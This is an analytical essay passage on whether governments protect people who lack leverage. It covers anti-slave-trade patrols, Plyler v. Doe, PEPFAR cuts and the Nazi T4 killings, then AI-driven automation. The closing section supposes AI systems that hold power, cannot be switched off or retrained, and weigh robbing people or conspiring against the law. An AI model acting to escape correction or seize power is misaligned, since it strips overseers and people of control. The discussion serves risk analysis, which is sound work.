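Their influence had limits. In 1846 Parliament equalised the sugar duties after all, and British demand for cheap sugar encouraged planters in Cuba and Brazil to buy more slaves. By the late 1840s traders were shipping over 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as in the 1780s. Britain was buying slave-grown sugar while paying for warships to stop the slave trade. At its peak, the campaign used over 14 per cent of the navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery*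 (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but the trade shrank decisively only when Brazil acted against it in 1850, shortly after British warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there.

By then the policy had other support. The Foreign Office had run a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and some politicians thought that giving up would damage Britain's prestige. This support helped defeat a motion in 1850 to bring the African patrols home.

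Some historians deny that Britain sacrificed much. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian sugar economy was already declining and that British capitalists no longer needed it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had ended a slave trade that was still growing. The figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising, but by 1850 the colonies' share of sugar had fallen to 15 per cent.

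Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's claim as discredited, but David Beck Ryden later argued that a sugar glut had cut the planters' profits just before 1807, which would have weakened their resistance to abolition. A slump could help explain the date of abolition, but it hardly explains sixty years of naval patrols.

Neither Drescher's nor Williams's account of British abolition supports the idea that being needed protects people. Drescher argues that Britain freed slaves while their work was still valuable. Williams argues that it freed them because it needed their work less, which would mean that being needed had kept them enslaved.

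### Free schooling for children without legal status

In 1975 Texas stopped paying for the schooling of children who were in the country illegally, and allowed schools to turn them away or charge them. Two years later the town of Tyler set a fee of $1,000 per child, according to Forum Together's *Plyler v. Doe and the Right of Undocumented Children*. The parents could not vote, most were too poor to pay, and they risked deportation if they protested. The Mexican-American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, sued on behalf of the children, and a federal judge let the families keep their names secret.

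In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Texas had to provide free public schooling to children who had entered the country illegally. The Fourteenth Amendment requires each state to give everyone within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws. Texas argued that this didn't cover people who had entered illegally, but all nine justices disagreed. They split over how strong a reason Texas needed to treat the children differently. A state can usually defend a law with almost any sensible reason, and the Court had held in 1973 that education was not a fundamental right.

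Justice William Brennan, who wrote the majority opinion, nevertheless demanded a stronger reason. He argued that it is unjust to punish children for crossing a border when they did not choose to cross it. He added that a child who never learns to read suffers for life. Texas said it wanted to save money and discourage illegal immigration. Brennan replied that families came for jobs rather than schools, and that many of the children would stay in the country permanently. If they grew up illiterate, he argued, they would add to the costs of unemployment, welfare and crime.

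This last argument is about return on investment, so the ruling doesn't show that the Court would have done as much for people who could never work. His argument about blame is the one British ministers later used against the two-child limit. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He agreed that leaving children uneducated was senseless, but thought elected politicians should decide.

Federal judges hold office for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, so they could protect these children without voters' support. The five justices in the majority had nothing to gain from the parents or to fear from Texans. Party doesn't explain their votes either, since Republican presidents had appointed four of them. In the earlier worked example, a judge's dependence on voters, *d*, would be close to 0, so the children depended on the judges' own sense of what was right. The judges could help an unpopular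 group because they didn't need anyone's support, the same independence that writers on AI fear in rulers.

Judges, however, differ from most rulers because they can decide only the cases people bring to them, rely on other officials to obey them, and don't pay for what they order. State and local taxpayers provided most of the roughly $16,500 per pupil that American public schools spent in 2023.

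Voters and legislators have sometimes tried to take the protection away. In 1994, 59 per cent of Californian voters approved Proposition 187, which would have excluded undocumented children from public schools, but a federal judge blocked it. In 1996 the US House of Representatives voted to let states charge these children or turn them away, but Congress dropped the measure from the final law after President Clinton threatened a veto. A 2011 Alabama law required schools to check pupils' immigration status, and about 2,000 Hispanic children stayed at home soon after it took effect. Courts blocked that part of the law too. Najarro (2026) notes in *Why the Heritage Foundation Is Targeting Plyler v. Doe* that neither state managed to weaken the ruling.

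New challenges to the ruling began in 2025. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that opposes the ruling, counts six states that have tried to challenge it. None of their bills had become law by February 2026. One bill in Tennessee would have let school districts refuse undocumented children or charge them tuition, and another would have made schools report pupils' immigration status to the police. Both failed, according to Education Next's *A Bad Supreme Court Decision Is Hard to Undo*, but a US House committee held a hearing on the ruling's "adverse effects" in the spring.

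*Plyler* applies in every state until the Supreme Court overturns it (Education Week, 2026). Education Next doubts that five of the present justices would support it. John Roberts, now the chief justice, was a young government lawyer when he helped write a memo criticising the decision on the day it came out. The justices do not depend on voters, but voters choose the presidents who choose them, so elections can still change the Court's rulings, though it may take decades.

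### American aid for people with HIV

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) treats people with HIV in countries such as Malawi and Mozambique. These patients have no leverage over the American government, so the programme is one of the best tests of whether a state will help people who have no leverage over it.

President George W. Bush created the AIDS programme PEPFAR in 2003, when the disease was killing about 3 million people a year, according to WHCP (2025), an American public radio station. Doctors, AIDS activists, black members of Congress and the singer Bono had called for more help, as had evangelical Christians, whose votes Bush needed. Some of his advisers also hoped the programme would make African countries more stable and friendlier to the United States. But Bush could probably have done much less without losing an election, and by most accounts he personally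 wanted the programme. The House approved it by 375 votes to 41. Altruism and religious norms seem to explain its founding better than fear of losing votes.

PEPFAR cost $4.9 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2026). That was less than 0.02 per cent of American national income. By Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, fighting the slave trade cost Britain about a hundred times as large a share of its national income.

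KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives the usual estimates that PEPFAR has saved 26 million lives and enabled 7.8 million babies to be born without HIV. These figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without the programme. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) instead compares death rates in 133 countries that received varying amounts from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of PEPFAR. It estimates that USAID's money prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, including 25.5 million from HIV. USAID's effect is hard to isolate because other donors often help the same countries. Another estimate, cited in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, is about a quarter lower, at 3.3 million deaths prevented a year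 from all causes. Even that would be an enormous benefit from an agency that cost the average taxpayer about 18 cents a day, according to WHYY's *Study*.

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid. A stop-work order then froze all of PEPFAR's programmes, including the supply of HIV drugs. A waiver on 1 February let some life-saving services resume, but many organisations struggled to get permission or payment. The administration later dissolved USAID. KFF found that the administration cancelled 71 per cent of the 379 global health awards that included work on HIV.

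Congress was still willing to spend money on these patients, who could do nothing for it. It had reauthorised PEPFAR four times since 2003, and it approved $4.8 billion for 2026, almost as much as before. However, the president could stop much of the work without Congress's agreement. Judges ordered the government to pay for work already done, but they did not stop it from cancelling awards, and the Supreme Court let it withdraw some global health money that was about to expire.

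The cuts affected some groups more than others. The waiver covered treatment, testing and the protection of babies from their mothers' infections, but it allowed preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. *US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (Ungar, 2026) describes a survey of 166 organisations. Most of those that had served sex workers, drug users, transgender people or men who have sex with men said they had permanently ended a service for them. Preventive drug use fell by 59 per cent among sex workers and 58 per cent among people who inject drugs, according to *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (Global Issues, 2026).

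Schneider and Ingram would have predicted this, because none of these patients had power over the US government, but mothers and babies had a better public image than sex workers. A good image did not always help. The waiver excluded non-medical help for orphans, and most organisations in the survey reported disruptions even to services the government had ordered them to continue.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Impact Counter's *PEPFAR Program Impact Tracker* estimated that the freeze caused the deaths of 159,272 adults and 16,954 children in its first year, using average death rates rather than a count of actual deaths. Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs* gives reasons to think such figures are too high. Early forecasts of about 200,000 deaths a year assumed that each dollar lost would lead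 to the same number of deaths, but officials prioritized treatment, and governments in the affected countries covered some of the shortfall.

PEPFAR reported supporting 20.5 million people on HIV drugs in 2025, only 100,000 fewer than in 2024. During the year, though, the number fell in 31 countries by a total of 3.7 million people, including 2.9 million in South Africa, before mostly recovering. Some of that fall may reflect missing reports rather than a lack of drugs. A July 2025 forecast by the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helps governments buy medicines, suggested 30,000 extra deaths over five years.

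Cavalcanti and colleagues forecast that the loss of all USAID's work, including its work on malaria and malnutrition, would cause over 14 million extra deaths by 2030. They assumed an 83 per cent cut in 2025, followed by a complete end to the funding. Congress has kept paying for some programmes, so their forecast is closer to a worst case than a prediction. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports a forecast that cuts by all donor countries would cause 9.4 million deaths on current trends, or 22.6 million if the cuts become severe.

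The administration maintains that PEPFAR is still working well, and in April 2026 it released treatment figures in its defence (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*, 2026). Outside researchers disputed its conclusions (Cullinan, *Researchers Dispute US Government’s Upbeat Data About PEPFAR’s Impact on HIV*, 2026). Both sides are partly right, because treatment has held up much better than prevention, and people who catch HIV today may not die of it for years.

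By late 2026, 32.1 million people worldwide were on HIV treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), although international aid for HIV had fallen by 18 per cent in 2025. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, thinks the worst effects of the cut may be still to come. The US State Department now plans five-year agreements under which poorer countries will gradually take over the cost (Smart, *After US aid upheaval, State Department lays out a new global health*). Some will find this very hard, because foreign money provides 94 per cent of Mozambique's spending on HIV and 80 per cent of Uganda's.

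PEPFAR, the US program that funds HIV treatment abroad, shows that altruism can last a long time without much leverage behind it. It survived for 22 years under presidents of both parties, which is strong evidence against the view that states never help people they don't need. But its low cost didn't save it from the cuts. The patients could not punish anybody for the freeze, and the American voters who cared about them did not stop it. Part of what remained depended on patients' leverage over their own governments. South African patients, for example, can vote against a government that lets them die.

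### The Nazi killing of disabled patients

Long before the Nazis came to power, some German doctors and lawyers argued that certain lives were worthless. In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche called for the killing of incurable patients. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination* recounts that the two men described such people as "ballast existences". The Nazis combined this view with racial theory, holding that disabled people weakened the nation's heredity and wasted its money.

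The killing began in 1939 with small children, whom staff poisoned or starved in special hospital wards. Hitler then signed a secret authorisation to kill adults and backdated it to the start of the war. Institutions had to fill in a form about each patient. The planners pretended they only wanted statistics, but the form heavily emphasised whether the patient could work, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. Institutions also had to report whether the patient had regular visitors. Teams of three doctors read the forms and chose who would die. By August 1941 the programme, known as T4 after its address in Berlin, had killed 70,273 people in six gas chambers.

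The planners of the German killing programme chose patients who couldn't work, and one of their statisticians calculated how much food and money the killings would save. The dependence thesis would lead us to fear this, but other countries had patients who were just as unable to work and did not build gas chambers for them. In wartime France, about 45,000 psychiatric patients died, mostly because they could not live on the official ration and had no way to get more food. In December 1942 the French government ordered extra rations for them. The French patients' lack of leverage was enough for officials to let them starve, but the German programme also needed people who believed that killing patients was right.

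That belief mattered more than patients' ability to work when the two conflicted. The German programme killed all Jewish patients whether or not they could work, according to the museum's research, quoted in *August 24* (Bush, 2016). Greed could also be enough to motivate killing once the authorities treated patients as worthless. In occupied Poland and nearby regions, SS and police units had murdered about 30,000 patients by autumn 1941 to make room for German settlers. The museum thinks their motives in Poland were mainly material.

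Many victims had loving relatives, who were often workers or soldiers the regime needed. The planners therefore lied to the families, sending each one an urn of ashes and a false cause of death. Some notices gave the cause as appendicitis for people whose appendix had been removed years earlier. Families who discovered the truth rarely had enough power to save even one person. *Nazi Medicine*, from the Austrian archive DÖW, describes how Anna Wödl tried desperately to protect her disabled son Alfred. The staff of a Vienna clinic murdered him in February 1941, when he was six.

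Church leaders had more influence. In July 1940 Paul Braune, a Protestant pastor who ran homes for disabled people, sent Hitler a detailed report on the killings, and the police locked him up for three months. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, condemned the killings from the pulpit, and copies of his sermon spread across Germany. The regime left him alone because he was so popular, according to T4-Denkmal's *Church representatives*.

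Galen said that killing the sick was murder, but he also appealed to his listeners' own interests. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities* quotes his warning that if the state could kill unproductive people, everyone would be in danger once they became old and frail. The insurance argument for disability benefits uses the same reasoning, that anyone may one day need the protection.

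Three weeks after the sermon, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June and he needed the public's support, so the protests probably influenced him. But the programme had also just reached its target of about 70,000 deaths, which the planners had calculated as one in every 1,000 Germans. The blog Finding Ruth quotes the historian Götz Aly, who thought Hitler had several reasons for the halt. The later killings suggest that public opinion changed the regime's methods more than its aims.

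*Euthanasia tactics* points out that the halt never applied to disabled children. From 1942 doctors and nurses also resumed killing adults in ordinary institutions, using drugs and starvation instead of gas, which made the deaths much easier to pass off as natural. Later victims included old people, people injured in air raids and foreign forced labourers, so Galen had been right about where the idea would lead. The museum puts the total at about 250,000, while Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, cites estimates from 200,000 to 275,000. On any of these figures, most victims died outside the programme Hitler had halted.

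The relatives and bishops had leverage only over killings they knew about, so the regime could satisfy them by hiding the deaths. Patients could not get word out themselves. Conscience alone saved few people, because when doctors declined to take part, as they usually could, the planners found others who were willing.

### Why some protections lasted

Whether a protection lasted may have depended on how many people had to agree to end it. Cost does not explain the pattern, since Britain maintained the most expensive protection for sixty years, while the United States cut PEPFAR, which was extremely cheap.

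| Group | Powerful people who cared | What it took to remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Africans at risk of slavery | Dissenters, who had many votes after 1832 | A majority in Parliament willing to anger those voters |
| Undocumented children | Five Supreme Court justices | Five justices willing to overturn the ruling |
| People with HIV abroad | Bush, churches and much of Congress | Orders from one president |
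| Disabled German patients | Relatives and some clergy | A secret authorisation from Hitler |

Some people cared about the group in all four cases, even in Nazi Germany. Their concern protected the group best where they could block a change, and worst where one man could act before anyone stopped him. A law that many officials must agree to repeal may therefore protect people with no leverage better than a larger number of sympathisers who have no say. But murder was still a crime in Germany throughout the killings, so even a strong law needs people who will enforce it.

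Beliefs about the group also mattered. Dissenters saw Africans as children of God, and Brennan saw the pupils as innocent. The Nazis taught that their victims were a burden. None of these groups had much power, so power can't explain these differences.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and famous cases are especially unrepresentative. Suppose that out of 100 powerless groups, governments rescue 5 at great expense, murder 5, and treat the other 90 with a mixture of modest help and neglect. If historians write mostly about the first 10, readers will think that powerless people are usually either rescued or murdered. The French patients who starved are far less well known than the German patients who died in gas chambers, and hardly anybody writes about institutions that kept feeding their patients through the war.

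Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign against the slave trade because it was the most extreme case they could find. They know of no other clear example of a state sacrificing so much to help foreigners, and they accept that one case cannot show how often states do this. They suggest also studying cases in which governments considered making large sacrifices to rescue people and decided against it, as the Allies did when they chose not to bomb Auschwitz.

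## Governments that no longer need people's work or taxes

In all four of those cases, the government still needed most of its people to work, pay taxes and fight, even where it had no use for the group at risk. If AI did the work and the fighting and obeyed its owners, while people still held office and owned property, anyone without much property would be in roughly the position of a pensioner. How bad that would be depends on whether people had lost only their economic leverage or their votes as well.

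### Keeping the vote without the work

Being able to vote has protected people better than being needed for their work. British pensioners produce little, but they made a government reverse most of its cut to winter fuel payments within a year. Farms in the American South could not run without black workers, yet black schools lost teachers after poll taxes and literacy tests kept those workers from voting.

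If elections still decided who governed after full automation, almost all voters would be living on public payments. A disabled man today needs relatives and sympathetic strangers to vote for his benefits. In an automated economy, nearly every voter would want a decent basic payment for themselves, so he would get one too. He would still rely on their votes for anything most people don't need, such as a full-time carer.

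The insurance motive would weaken even if everybody kept the vote. A worker supports disability benefits partly because she might lose her ability to earn, but in this economy she would already have lost it. The owners of AI companies, data centres and land would be the people with large incomes to protect. An owner might want a guaranteed minimum in case he lost everything, but that is much less likely than a worker developing a bad back.

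Voters could also tax the owners heavily, as the poor majority does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model once it gets the vote. Owners would therefore have more reason than ever to want elections to stop mattering.

### Whether elections would last

Duvenaud claims that Western states treated people well because they needed them, and he thinks votes would lose their force without other leverage behind them. In his January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that somebody who declares himself president on the radio today still has to win over commanders and soldiers. Ordinary people can ring a soldier they know to find out who is in charge. If a handful of administrators control a robot army, they have nobody to win over. Protest would also get harder. Canadian truckers protested a vaccine rule during the pandemic by parking in the capital and honking for weeks, which people can't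 do once they no longer drive trucks for a living.

Duvenaud also expects governments to have a new motive for restricting protest. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and could get richer only by pressing for larger payments, many would become full-time activists, and the state would collapse if it let them all agitate freely. Rob Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their power while making more trouble than ever. Duvenaud answered that the trouble would provoke the government into taking their power away. That is possible, but British pensioners already have free time and live largely on public payments, and they haven't made the country ungovernable.

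His examples of states that live on oil are Saudi Arabia and Norway. In Saudi Arabia, many of the princes' relatives hold undemanding jobs that they would lose if they caused trouble. Norway was already a strong democracy when its oil industry began, and it committed itself to sharing the money, so people may do better to secure guarantees before automation than to ask for them afterwards. Eibl and Hertog found that revolutionary threats made oil-rich governments share more, but a robot army would remove much of a government's fear of revolution.

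Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people in these gradual scenarios are far too passive. He argues that the scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the decline and none that slows it. People who expected machines to ruin them have organised before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

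These examples are not very comforting, because Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. His point about timing is more useful. By a "social singularity" he means a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. People who expect to lose their leverage may use it while they still have it, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail may all withdraw their money and make it fail.

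### Competition between states

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, but think incentives shape societies more in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, unlike the foraging societies before them. Industrial states later became freer because they needed educated workers, prosperous consumers and scientists who could think for themselves.

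They also rely on *Anarchy as Architect*, which Morgan MacInnes and colleagues published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). In its model, states can choose only among kinds of society strong enough to survive against rivals. A new technology that makes better societies possible may still leave people worse off if it also makes a harsher and much stronger society possible.

Suppose a state needs at least four-fifths of its strongest rival's strength to survive. Before AI, the strongest possible society has strength 10 and gives its people welfare 8. AI makes two others possible, a generous society with strength 14 and welfare 10, and a harsh one with strength 20 and welfare 4. Nearly everyone would prefer the generous society. But once one state adopts the harsh society, its rivals need strength 16 to survive, so they have to adopt it too, and welfare falls from 8 to 4.

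The result depends on how much weaker than its strongest rival a state can be and still survive. If a state could survive with two-thirds of that rival's strength, as nuclear weapons or reliable allies might allow, the generous society would last. The result also depends on how much strength a state loses by being generous, which nobody can measure yet.

Jedlička cites the military historian Alex Roland, who compared technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Allan Dafoe answers this in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that technology opens the door but military and economic competition forces people through it, because a group that refuses a useful technology may eventually lose its resources to one that doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly assumes that states put their own strength first because no authority above them can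 guarantee their safety.

Competition might be less harsh with fewer competitors. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a mathematical model, made in reply to MacInnes and colleagues, in which two powers can reach a stable balance while both keep spending heavily on welfare. This may be closer to a world in which the United States and China lead in AI. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses better than the United States because its protections for workers are stronger. But on the pessimists' view, Europe could keep those protections only if it stayed strong enough to resist its rivals.

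Drago and Laine consider two ways of escaping the competition. One country or company might dominate all the others, but if its leaders were corrupt, nobody could remove them. AI might also help rivals reach agreements, but The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI will replace workers before it makes such agreements possible. Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's leverage than find ways to do without it, so they want companies to build technologies that keep people economically useful.

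### Living on property

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might concentrate power, doubts that people in general would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. Reliable AI advisers could invest for them and warn them of danger. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half and give it to people.

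But Davidson agrees that only a small fraction of people would own much, and that governments would have less incentive to look after the rest. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether presidents and company heads would lose power as well. That disagreement matters less for a pensioner without savings, who would lose her leverage either way.

Davidson has a suggestion that would help her. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. If each person received £400,000 and earned 4 per cent a year on it, they would have £16,000 a year to spend. The government would not have to decide every year to give them this income.

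Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf, apparently a co-author, pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If the government seizes the savings of a woman who earns £30,000 in wages and £4,000 from those savings, she loses about 12 per cent of her income, whereas someone who can't earn a wage and lives on an endowment would lose all of his if it were seized.

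An endowment might still be safer than a yearly payment, because a government would have to take people's property openly instead of quietly letting a benefit shrink. Ordinary investments protect people less reliably. In January 2026, Duvenaud complained that most of the big AI companies were privately owned, so ordinary investors couldn't buy shares in them. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but a public listing would help only people with money to invest.

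Recent economic models show how much policy could affect who gains from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI replaces all human workers but the total supply of labour stays the same, so AI's owners receive what workers used to earn. The AI labour is divided according to a number called lambda, with equal shares for everyone if lambda is zero. The higher lambda is, the more each person's share depends on how wealthy they were when the technology arrived. Markets or politics could determine the division. A government would presumably want lambda close to zero if it answered to people without property, but high if it answered to the owners.

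*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies with doing nothing at three stages: when AI is only a tool, when it has taken over some essential tasks, and when it has taken over all of them. It predicts that inequality will grow by default because each person has only one brain to work with, while a few people can own most of the capital. The paper shows what each policy would do if adopted, but doesn't explain why a government that didn't need people's work or taxes would adopt any of them.

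People's spending seems to give them little leverage over firms, even though firms need customers. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm. Each firm automates anyway because it would lose out if it held back alone, and both workers and owners end up worse off. Only a tax on automation changes this incentive in the model, and a country that introduced one by itself might drive firms abroad. People's spending would give them even less leverage if they lived on payments funded by taxes on firms, because firms as a group would only be getting their own money back.

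### Kings and aristocrats

Duvenaud compares people who own an automated economy without running it to the British monarchy. The king once had real power over the state, but Parliament and other institutions gradually took over the decisions. As one reply to Davidson notes, the tax office still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or what happens to it. Duvenaud also thinks that although aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, most of the new wealth from the Industrial Revolution went to others, and aristocrats ended up slightly poorer. That is doubtful for aristocrats whose property the new economy needed, such as coal or land beneath growing cities, some of whom became extremely rich.

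Another commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II's opponents overthrew him, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings had good reason to give way when Parliament asked. On this account, kings lost power to people who had plenty of leverage, so their fall is a poor precedent for a slow decline that nobody intends. A gentler explanation in the same discussion is that kings and nobles read commoners such as Voltaire, and some came to agree with them.

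Losing a useful function doesn't settle how people will be treated, as the history of royal families shows. Britain has kept its royal family in luxury for centuries, although it could easily manage without one. Russian revolutionaries shot the tsar and his children. These cases are an imperfect guide to how a government would treat a whole population, which costs far more to support than one family.

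### What rulers might give freely

Governments might still be able to afford to support people whose work they no longer need. In a country of 100 people where half work and produce £60,000 each, total output is £3 million, and giving £15,000 to each of the other 50 takes a quarter of it. If AI then raises output tenfold, to £30 million, giving £15,000 to all 100 people takes only 5 per cent. Davidson thinks his critics may not appreciate how cheap it would be to keep everyone alive, and Duvenaud accepts that people might keep receiving a small share forever.

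If support is this cheap, a few altruists might be enough. Suppose five owners share the £30 million equally. Any one of them could support the whole country with a quarter of his income. If each independently has only a one-in-three chance of being willing, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one is.

This calculation assumes that the owners decide independently. People who have won the same competition and move in the same circles might all conclude that supporting unproductive people is a waste. An owner who wants to help also needs the others to let him. Nazi Germany killed many disabled patients whose relatives loved them. Help can also end even when it costs little, as the cuts to PEPFAR showed.

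Low costs also weaken the argument from competition, because a state that spends 5 per cent of its output on its people is not much weaker than one that spends nothing. If output doubled every four years and the payments stayed the same, that share would fall below 1 per cent within twelve years.

But people need land and energy as well as money. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that there might be a long and comfortable period before these became scarce. After that, he said, a community living on an acre of land might seem scandalously wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of simulated beings that many people found more deserving. He notes that property taxes already push some old people out of houses larger than they need. Wiblin replied that leaving the Earth to people would use only a tiny share of the resources available in space. That would work only if somebody could enforce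 the arrangement against others who wanted the land.

Even a well-meaning owner might not support living people. Another reply to Davidson imagines an oligarch who instead honours humanity by paying for a simulation of its greatest moments. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the harm, but they argue in The Intelligence Curse that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. Their example is that international tensions have risen sharply even though the world is richer than ever.

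Legitimacy would protect people less than it does now. Qaboos had to justify overthrowing his father partly because Omanis might otherwise have joined the rebels. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would have much less need to justify herself. She might still want foreign governments, or the few people who could replace her, to think well of her, but they may not care how she treats the poor.

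Norms that depend on other people's disapproval would weaken for the same reason, while those that officials follow out of conscience could last. The government's AI systems might also uphold some rules. Kulveit warned that if these systems served the state and not a particular leader, human leaders would only rubber-stamp decisions. If they were loyal to a president, they would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson replied by asking why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, which include protecting its people. This suggests that a constitution could keep some force without popular leverage, but only if the AI systems obeyed it even when the president didn't want them to.

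Elites who help people out of altruism don't need anything in return, so automation doesn't directly threaten that help. But later generations might not share their altruism. A billionaire who grew up among working people may feel that he owes them something, but his grandchildren may not if they have never met anyone whose work they needed.

### When almost everyone is a dependant

Only about half of Britain's population has a job, if we count children and pensioners, so welfare states like Britain's don't show that a productive majority will support a dependent minority. Workers have personal reasons to support the other half, since they were once children themselves, and most expect to be pensioners and have relatives who don't work. Full automation would increase the number of dependants and remove this large group of people who both pay for support and expect to need it.

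A government would then lose less by breaking a promise. If it cut pensions, it would no longer risk scaring workers out of paying contributions, although it could still lose an election.

Automation would also change who seems to deserve help. In surveys, Danes and Americans were both much harsher towards a man who didn't want a job than towards an injured worker. When there are no jobs, nobody can be blamed for not having one, so people might become more generous. But people also tend to reward past contributions, which would favour those who had worked before automation over those born after it. The surveys mostly measured the opinions of people who work or expect to, so they are weak evidence of what a small class of owners would think of everyone else.

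Dependants would also have new reasons to resent one another. Today, a neighbour who earns more usually takes nothing from anyone else. If everyone lives on shares of a fixed fund, a larger payment for one group means smaller payments for the others. Duvenaud fears each group would argue that the others' way of life deserved less support. He acknowledges that the groups could instead campaign together for a larger fund.

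Family size would also become a political question. If every couple had four children who survived, the population would double each generation, and a fund for 100 people would have to support 3,200 after five generations. Davidson thinks generous limits on family size would be enough at first, with stricter ones later. Whoever set those limits would decide which future people received support.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud predicted that people would adapt to whatever rules decided who received payments, because work would no longer affect their income. The groups that campaigned best would tend to do best. People with severe intellectual disabilities would be no less productive than their neighbours, but they would still need someone to argue for them, and that person would now compete for money from the same fund.

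## AI systems that need nothing from people

Voting, taxing owners and guaranteeing everyone a fund all depend on people still holding the offices and owning the machines. If AI systems held the power themselves, and nobody could switch them off or retrain them, most of the reasons for looking after powerless people would disappear.

An AI has no disabled relatives to vote for, and it will never become disabled itself, so it has no reason to support disability benefits as insurance. It needs legitimacy only if somebody can withhold obedience, and people could not do that if the AI needed neither their work nor their soldiers. Other AIs might be able to withhold it, so a norm that AIs enforced on one another could still protect people. An AI could also protect people out of ideology, conscience or altruism, but it would have to get these motives from its training.

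In the earlier formula, *d* is now 0, so the result depends entirely on *h*, the ruler's own concern for each person, unless the law deters the ruler from robbing people.

### People as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people worry too much about what future robots will value and too little about which laws they will obey. When he had asked his students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Most experts at a workshop around the same time thought the important thing was to give robots the right values.

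Hanson compared both groups to somebody who has to emigrate. She would want friends, cheap goods, a demand for her skills and protection from thieves. She would not look for a country full of short, sickly people, or choose one by reading surveys of national values. If she were retiring, she would care less about the demand for her skills but just as much about protection from thieves. Hanson thinks that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be in the position of retirees. They could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy, provided the robots respected their property. He thinks robots are most likely to do so if they settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves.

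Real retirees are in a stronger position. They can choose between countries, and Spain welcomes British pensioners partly because they spend money there. But a government can keep its promises exactly and still let what it promised lose value, as Britain has by freezing some pensions paid abroad.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and inheritance contracts, to make promises to people harder to break. Older generations could use these contracts to save and to pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. If the AIs' economy grew up on the same contract law, breaking promises to people would cast doubt on every other contract. Hanson thinks this would be much easier than proving that no later generation of AIs could acquire bad values. Pensions get some protection this way today, but only because workers expect to become pensioners, whereas AIs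 don't expect to become people.

### When robbing people would be costly

Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, at first thought that law would protect people only from AIs about as weak as themselves. It seems that an AI should take a person's property whenever it would gain more from the property than it would lose by stealing it, including the loss of anything the person would have produced with it. Grace partly changed her mind because this reasoning covers only one AI facing one person. If there are many AIs, each has to consider what the others will do.

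She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to persuade a majority, measured by power, to abandon that commitment all at once. Any AI it approached might report it, and a bigger conspiracy would be easier to discover. Success would also be dangerous for the robbers, because once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects it to happen again, and many of the robbers may be in the next minority.

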